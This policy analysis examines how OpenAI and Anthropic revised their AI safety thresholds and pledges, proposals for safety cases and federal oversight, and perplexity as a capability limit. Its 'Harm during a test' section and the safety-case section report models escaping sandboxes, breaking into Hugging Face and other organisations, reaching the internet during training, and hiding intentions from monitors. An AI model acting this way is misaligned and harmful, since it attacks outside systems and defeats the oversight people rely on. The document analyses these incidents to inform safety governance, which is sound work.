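| From August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite | Rules to cover training as well as release | Being redefined | GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity |

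Some thresholds were removed or raised as models approached them, which is when a developer has most to gain from a change. In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. By July 2026, it had dropped that threshold. To reach the new one, a model had to be able to replace the company's whole research staff or help double the pace of progress. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold had come mainly from a survey of its staff.

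This change may be justified, because a threshold is of little use once nobody can test for it. To address models near the threshold, Anthropic promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 that it would report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model, and it published a report for Opus 4.6. It also acknowledges in version 3.4 that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to the entry-level threshold.

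The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic's security standard for its stricter safeguards had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is certainly hard, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

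OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. The 2023 draft required tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this interval to Anthropic's longer one, because a model's risks could change after a threefold or smaller increase in effective compute. Version 2 ties testing mainly to planned releases and major internal uses, though OpenAI can add a test during development if its forecasts justify one.

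### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would handle its own part by banning political campaigning with its products, investigating influence operations and supporting laws that help people trace AI-made content.

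This argument is reasonable, because it is hard to say how persuasive a model must be to cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI does not seem to have made the change to allow the release of a particular model, since it had rated o1, its leading model in late 2024, "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high".

The main objection is that a ban on political campaigning, one of the replacements, applies to people who use a model after its release, whereas a tracked category can stop the release. Manipulation could also do great damage through millions of small effects, none severe by itself. And OpenAI does track self-improvement, though it kills nobody directly, because it could cause a rapid acceleration that may be impossible to undo. A critic could argue that mass manipulation that brings a government to power may also be impossible to undo.

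Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation shows that a company can write one, but not that the threshold works. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers harmful manipulation and applies mainly to models that the company has already released. The laws therefore seem to have led OpenAI to restore some of what it removed, but persuasion still has no High or Critical level that could keep a model from being released.

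### The clause about rivals

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose a rival's safeguards block 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 99%. If the models are equally capable and each request is independent, an attacker who tries the rival's model ten times has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then protect almost nobody but still get in the way of legitimate users. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, made a similar argument about Astra in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra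 Model on Security Concerns*. He said attackers already use openly available models with similar abilities, so limiting access mostly hurts defenders.

The conclusion changes if attackers get few attempts. With one request to each model, the attacker succeeds 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI lowered its blocking rate from 99% to 60%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the attacker's chance of success would rise to 70%. Only the condition about overall risk would forbid this, and OpenAI itself would estimate that risk.

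Small adjustments could also compound. If ten adjustments across the industry each raised the risk by 5%, which a company might not consider meaningful, the total increase would be 63%. The relative standards that Stelling and colleagues criticised could therefore weaken protection everywhere, even if every company followed its own rules.

The requirement to announce an adjustment is a good safeguard, but it may not cover every case. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI has also moved toward greater caution. When it paused some training in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the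 meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic later summarised its 2023 position as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original commitment had no exception for competition. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not and make its decisions more transparent.

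The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. It worries that careless developers would then set the pace of AI development, and it argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers and that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

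Whether a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and everyone else's add 3. A pause removes Anthropic's 1 point, so it makes the world less safe only if it raises the others' risk from 3 points to more than 4. This could happen if Anthropic's research makes rivals much safer, or if its customers move to a careless company. It is less likely if rivals would have released much the same models anyway. Anthropic gives no estimate.

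The new policy also removes a constraint when it is most likely to matter. A promise to stop is easy to keep while models are harmless, so its value depends on whether a company keeps it once stopping is expensive. Every developer can cite its competitors as a reason to continue, so if all of them reason as Anthropic does, none will stop, even if all would prefer that everyone did. An unconditional promise by one leading company might have helped break this deadlock by giving governments and rivals something to rely on.

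Anthropic could answer that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one it would break under pressure. It also changed the policy before it needed the exception, since it said in version 3 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". That is better than abandoning a pledge just before a release. But its remaining commitments to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, which a company can rarely get, so they will probably bind Anthropic much less often than the old pledge would have.

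OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 suggest that a leading developer can stop briefly on its own. But they lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether one could sustain the open-ended pause that Anthropic's pledge could have required.

### Harm during a test

Most of these rules concern what happens to a model after testing, but in mid-July 2026 two OpenAI models did harm during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model used an unknown software flaw to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's account in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity exam. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

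AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had also broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and that more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown.

A nursing candidate can fail her exam without hurting a patient, but a cyber test can itself cause harm because it gives a capable model tools and a goal that involves attacking something. Better elicitation makes the test more dangerous by removing the model's refusals and giving it better tools. A thorough test therefore needs strong containment before anyone knows how capable the model is.

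OpenAI's thresholds gave limited protection here because Sol was rated only High in cybersecurity, and most safeguards at that level apply before release or large-scale internal use, not during development.

OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This resembles failing to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold, except that the low estimate weakened the protection around the test instead of leading to an unsafe release.

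OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind.

Containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

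### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its framework, most of which, Constantin noted, dated from December 2023. It wanted rules that covered training as well as release and considered the environment a model operates in. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory evaluation of alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended) before wider internal use.

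On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and no longer gave models in frontier training live access to the internet.

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them for decisions about developing AI models as well as releasing them. A safety case for a training run might work like this:

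1. The developer states a claim, such as that the model will not damage outside systems during the run.
2. It lists the ways in which the claim could be false.
3. It answers each one. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework already suggests possible answers: the model lacks the ability, follows its instructions reliably, cannot act without someone noticing in time or has no route out.
4. It supplies evidence for each answer, such as the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox.
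5. A reviewer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The risk of an unnoticed escape depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox and the monitoring has a 10% chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding. AFP mentions OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model that knows someone is monitoring it can learn to conceal its intentions in its reasoning. If the monitoring misses half of such a model's escapes, the chance is 1 in 200, five times as high.

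An important advantage of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a fixed threshold, a developer can usually proceed until a test shows that the model may have crossed it, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show first that proceeding is safe. This matters when tests have saturated or elicitation is poor, because a lack of evidence of danger no longer counts in the model's favour. A safety case can also cover a model's inclinations and the security of the test environment, which both mattered at Hugging Face but are not part of a cyber capability threshold.

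Fixed thresholds limit a developer's discretion better than written arguments do. A company that wants to continue can always write a more persuasive argument, and a reviewer who works there may want to accept it. Anthropic moved in the same direction as OpenAI in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it asks for a "strong argument" for safety instead of assigning models to safety levels. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

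Developers that use safety cases still need fixed cutoffs. Somebody must decide which training runs count as "frontier" and how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes is also a fixed cutoff, and it is useful because staff can stop without first having to win an argument. It is probably best to use fixed cutoffs to decide when a developer needs a safety case and when it must stop, and use the safety case to make the decisions in between.

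### How well the changes were justified

To be justified, a change to a cutoff needs evidence about the right question, a specific reason published in advance, and continued reporting against the old cutoff. OpenAI's August rewrite is strongest on evidence, because a real attack had shown that harm could occur before release. OpenAI also rated Astra by the existing levels while it worked on new ones, so outsiders could see that the model had crossed the old cutoff.

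Version 2, the old framework, required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it could not rule out Critical capability on 7 August, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced Astra's rating and described the safeguards required for Critical capability in the same post. It began releasing the model two days later. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but OpenAI set the standard and judged its own compliance when it had a finished product ready to release.

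OpenAI gave a clear reason for dropping persuasion, but it introduced the five criteria and removed the category in the same document. The criteria were partly based on Meta's framework, which makes it less likely that OpenAI designed them to exclude persuasion. OpenAI could still have kept publishing a persuasion rating for each new model.

Anthropic gave a specific reason for ending its pledge, but little evidence that a pause would have backfired. Its industry-wide recommendations partly replace reporting against the old threshold, because readers can compare them with what the company does. Anthropic could also publish its best judgment of whether each new model crosses the entry-level research threshold, even if crossing it no longer triggers anything.

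### Letting someone else set the levels

John Strand, who owns a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier developers could not be trusted to police themselves, because they had warned for more than a year that safeguards were necessary but had not added them. The developers partly agree that outsiders should have a role. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that governments require testing, outside evaluation and disclosure. Shared rules would remove the competitive disadvantage that both companies give as a reason for making their promises conditional.

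In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed a federal hazard scale. The copy on the Washington Sun's website names no author or sponsor, and its publisher is unidentified, so it is hard to judge whose interests it serves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the leading companies and check safeguards during development. Those checks could have caught the gap in monitoring before the Hugging Face incident.

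The proposal bases its levels on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material, but nobody has an equally direct measure of dangerous ability in AI. The proposal would give the agencies six months to publish the levels. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that an earlier OpenAI plan for federal rules relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. To meet the six-month deadline, the agencies would probably have to borrow the developers' own descriptions and tests, at least at first.

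Other proposals divide the work differently:

| Proposal | Who sets the line | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act, July 2026 | Developers write their own frameworks | Licensed independent organisations judge whether these reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
| Sanders and Casar, announced September 2026 | Congress, by permanently banning "superintelligence" | Not specified in the published summary |
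| Senator Cantwell, October 2026 | NIST writes risk-based standards | Independent auditors, before release |
| Federal hazard scale, November 2026 | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies |

The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This plan needs less new science than a hazard scale, but the independent organisations would still have to decide what "acceptable" means. Senator Cantwell's standards would cover agents that escape from secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance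 Framework for Frontier AI*. They therefore address the July incident more directly than most company thresholds do.

Sanders and Casar would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could overthrow the government. A fixed line like this is hard to evade once a model has clearly crossed it. But it would be difficult to decide when a model has crossed it, because current models far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others.

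The US government may already be using secret capability thresholds. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing new models but kept its standards confidential. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Keeping some test questions secret is sensible, but if the thresholds are secret too, the government can change them without anyone noticing, a freedom that critics object to companies having.

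The government also has little capacity to do this work. The federal centre that assesses AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. If Congress wants the centre to help set credible hazard levels, it will need to provide more money, protect the staff from political pressure and require them to publish their reasons when they change a level.

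## Training compute and perplexity as single-number limits

A small government agency could more easily enforce a limit on AI models if it were a single number that anyone could calculate. Lawmakers first chose training compute, and the EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same number.

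### How the compute thresholds aged

A developer can work out a model's training compute before it starts. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, which is just below the EU's line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just above the line, though probably not noticeably more dangerous.

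Lawmakers could accept such cases because compute was a good guide to ability at the time. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute rises, and the largest models were usually the most capable. The EU's threshold was close to the compute used in the largest training runs of early 2023. The US threshold was higher than that of any run then known, so it would mainly have covered the next generation of models.

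Better algorithms have since weakened the connection. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's research threshold, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. A model with the same abilities would then fall below both limits.

Developers also rely more now on reinforcement learning and on test-time compute, which a model uses while it works on an answer. Brundage and colleagues give the compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. California's law fixes part of the problem by counting reinforcement learning towards the total. No training threshold can count test-time compute, because that depends on how long each user lets the model run.

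Lowering the limit would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how Anthropic tried to avoid covering harmless models in June 2026. Its proposed federal rules would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only if the company also has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. That exempts most small companies, although revenue is an even worse guide to what a company's model can do than compute is. Anthropic wanted an annual review of the criteria and an eventual move to capability thresholds.

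Magic, a small developer of coding models, uses a benchmark score to decide when to begin full testing for dangerous abilities. In the policy that METR compared with other companies' frameworks, the trigger is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of competitive programming problems. The score reflects gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, which a compute threshold can miss. But LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, so 50% may be easier or harder to reach from one year to the next. A model could also be good at biology but too weak at programming to trigger the tests. If every serious model eventually passes 50%, the rule will require full testing for all of them, which takes time but does not miss any that cross a capability threshold.

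### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures the result of training instead of the amount of computing. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To calculate its perplexity, a tester takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

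Suppose the model gave the four correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 100^(1/4), or about 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of ln(1/p) over all tokens. In this example it is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15.

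The same calculation shows how well the model could compress the text. The best possible code stores a token with probability p in log₂(1/p) bits, so likely tokens take fewer bits than unlikely ones. A model that predicts the text better can therefore also compress it further. The four tokens would take 1, 2, 0.32 and 3.32 bits, an average of 1.66.

A log-perplexity of 1.15 in natural logarithms is the same performance as about 1.66 in base 2. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* uses natural logarithms, while Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* uses base 2. OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which standard machine-learning software calculates with natural logarithms, so its published figures almost certainly use them too. The base doesn't change which of two models scores better, but a shared limit would have to specify it, because 0.70 in natural logarithms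 is about 1.01 in base 2.

### Pachocki's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He also published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the company had kept out of the training data.

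The perplexities in the table are calculated assuming natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
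| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| OpenAI's forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New ones, which it can't predict |

These small differences compound over a passage. The recent model scores 0.23 lower than GPT-3.5, so it typically gives 100 tokens of actual text a probability about ten billion (e²³) times as high.

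Pachocki describes AI development as two stages. Pre-training creates a model with abilities that are hard to predict, and later work, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, draws them out. He expects perplexity to remain useful longer than benchmarks, because the tests that suited GPT-2 were no use for GPT-4. Perplexity would also show faster progress whether people or AI systems had caused it. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which requires someone to decide how much of an acceleration is due to AI.

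He thinks this may soon matter. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at about 0.76 began to produce results he considered groundbreaking. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, while methods for checking models' alignment become less reliable.

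He proposes a common limit that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

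Pachocki's proposed limit has no number yet. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, not the proposed ceiling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the milestone was undefined, with no method of measuring it and nobody to verify it.

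OpenAI's figures show that its models became more capable as their perplexity fell. The figures are weaker evidence that perplexity determines when a particular ability appears, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi makes this point about the mathematics results and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

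### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

Mint's *Explained* repeats four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Scores are hard to compare between companies, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out progress made after pre-training, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

The most serious of these is the progress that perplexity leaves out. A model that reasons in steps before it answers can solve much harder problems, but its perplexity does not change. In OpenAI's own chart, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, while GPT-5, released within that period, scored 69. A perplexity limit that GPT-4 passed with a little room to spare would probably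 have allowed GPT-5 as well.

Pachocki could reply that the later techniques only drew out what GPT-4's kind of pre-training had already made possible, so a limit on perplexity is a limit on a model's potential. This may be true, but it makes the limit hard to use. If people can keep finding new abilities in a model for three years, a developer finishing pre-training can't know how dangerous a model with a given perplexity could become. The developer would need to leave a large margin for future elicitation and guess its size.

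Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some log-perplexity left, and the significance of a small improvement depends on this unknown floor. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. A model at 0.76 then has 0.16 of avoidable error, and improving to 0.69 removes 44% of it. If the floor is 0.40, the same improvement removes only 19%. Pachocki expects progress to appear slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger increase in ability. Lowering a perplexity limit in equal steps might therefore permit increasingly large gains in ability.

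Scores are hard to compare across companies because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a company switches to longer tokens and needs 5% fewer of them for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model at 0.91 would then score about 0.96 with no change in its ability, and that increase is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This may have affected OpenAI's own chart, since thezvi mentions a concern that it does not correct for the new tokens introduced with GPT-4o. If so, the chart understates progress after GPT-4.

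Microsoft has shown that two companies can produce comparable scores if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this a special case and suggested that companies may in future need to report bits per byte:

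bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The number of bytes in a text does not depend on how a company divides it into tokens, so a company can no longer change the result by using longer tokens. Longer tokens raise the log-perplexity per token but reduce the number of tokens by the same factor.

A limit set in bits per byte would still require a choice of text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the common practice of reporting one perplexity for a large mixed collection of text. They built a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, because a good score on one kind may not carry over to another. OpenAI's choice to test on its own code is defensible for its recent models, which do much of their work in code, but Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability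 of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A rival's model trained on less code would look weaker on this test than it is, so it could become more capable before reaching the limit.

### The statement of 30 November and the replies

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. In an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that progress would first depend on monitoring and alignment, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

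In the statement, OpenAI proposed that limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people should change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

The statement describes perplexity as a basis for these thresholds when "used alongside other evaluations". This is more cautious than relying on perplexity alone, but the phrase could describe two different rules. Suppose a model does alarmingly well on a cyber test, but its perplexity is still above the limit and so does not cross the threshold. If crossing either threshold is enough to require stronger safeguards, the developer must add them. If the model has to cross both, the developer does not have to add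 them, and the perplexity test has made the rule weaker than the cyber test alone would be. Brundage and colleagues suggest the stricter rule for deciding which models to audit, with one sufficient threshold for general ability and others for specific risks.

Several researchers welcomed the essay but doubted parts of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity was a natural measure to track and base limits on. One of her colleagues, who posts as Tenobrus, was unsure that it was the right measure for controlling the pace of AI but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Accounting for these efficiency gains is probably perplexity's clearest advantage over the older thresholds. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute, the company can avoid a compute limit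 but not a perplexity limit.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out code is small. A more basic limitation, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS, is that a low perplexity does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

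Anthropic offered a different plan on the same day as OpenAI's statement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws with five elements: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, limits on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to control the pace of development. Under these laws, regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei considers these elements a minimum. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January.

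OpenAI has named something to measure but has not named anyone to check it. Anthropic has described who would do the checking, but thezvi complains that it has not proposed a concrete alternative measure. Evaluators with employee-like access could check perplexity too. Anthropic had not published its own scores, and thezvi suggests that US securities law may have made publishing them difficult until 14 December because the company had just listed its shares.

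### Is perplexity like an IQ score?

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of model IQ. An IQ score is useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, now known as *g*. Researchers have since found the same pattern in nearly every large and varied set of mental tests, although they still disagree about whether it has a single cause or arises because different abilities help each other develop.

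The strength of the pattern determines how much one number can summarise. If every pair among n tests has the same correlation r, the best single summary accounts for

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of the variation in scores. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 55%. Results with people are usually around half, so two people with the same IQ can still have quite different strengths.

The figure for AI models is sometimes much higher. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the benchmark scores of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found a general factor that accounted for 85% of the variation. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks that same year and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the results better than one.

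A high figure may partly reflect which models the researchers include. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but a tall ten-year-old does not necessarily have a large vocabulary. Similarly, a leaderboard with small old models and large new ones will show a strong general factor even if the leading models of any one month differ mainly in what they specialize in. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of one another, so 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 people would.

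The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a general factor in practice. It combines many benchmarks with a formula similar to the one behind the nursing exam:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%. Epoch estimates all three from the benchmark results. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. It can therefore compare GPT-4 with newer models that have saturated GPT-4's benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, as they are for IQ, and Epoch set GPT-5's score at 150.

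The formula assumes a single general ability, so a good fit is only modest evidence that one exists. Epoch also found a smaller second pattern that the general score leaves out. It called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at long tasks with software tools, and worse at mathematics and images, than expected from their general ability.

Epoch's index is closer to IQ than perplexity is, because it combines many tasks and includes what models gain after pre-training. Perplexity comes from a single task, though it can predict results on others well. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that, across about 30 public models from various organisations, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well a model compressed text. But a close relationship with average scores does not show when a particular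 ability will appear.

Perplexity also lacks the human scale that the name IQ suggests. An IQ of 100 is the average for a population, but there is no log-perplexity at which a model becomes as intelligent as a person. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI passed human level before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's first principle concerns how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, so perplexity can't show whether a model has reached such a limit.

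### Whether a general score can locate a specific danger

Even a general score that measures overall ability well will misjudge some models on a specific skill. Suppose that general ability and skill at cyberattack have a correlation of 0.9, which is very strong, and that both follow bell curves. Among models with the same general score, the standard deviation of cyber skill would still be √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times its value across all models. A model whose predicted cyber skill is half of that all-model standard deviation below a threshold would have about a 13% chance of being above it.

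To keep this chance to 1% or less, a developer would have to set its general cutoff one standard deviation lower than the threshold implies, and it would then treat many harmless models as dangerous. That may be acceptable if crossing the cutoff only means more tests, but not if it means stopping development.

Thezvi reads GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as having similar perplexities, so a perplexity limit would have treated them alike despite their different cyber capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, no model could yet complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber puzzles, whereas GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish the institute's 32-step network attack.

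GPT-6 Astra shows the same problem within a single model. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattack but below High for self-improvement, and one score with one cutoff could not have produced both ratings.

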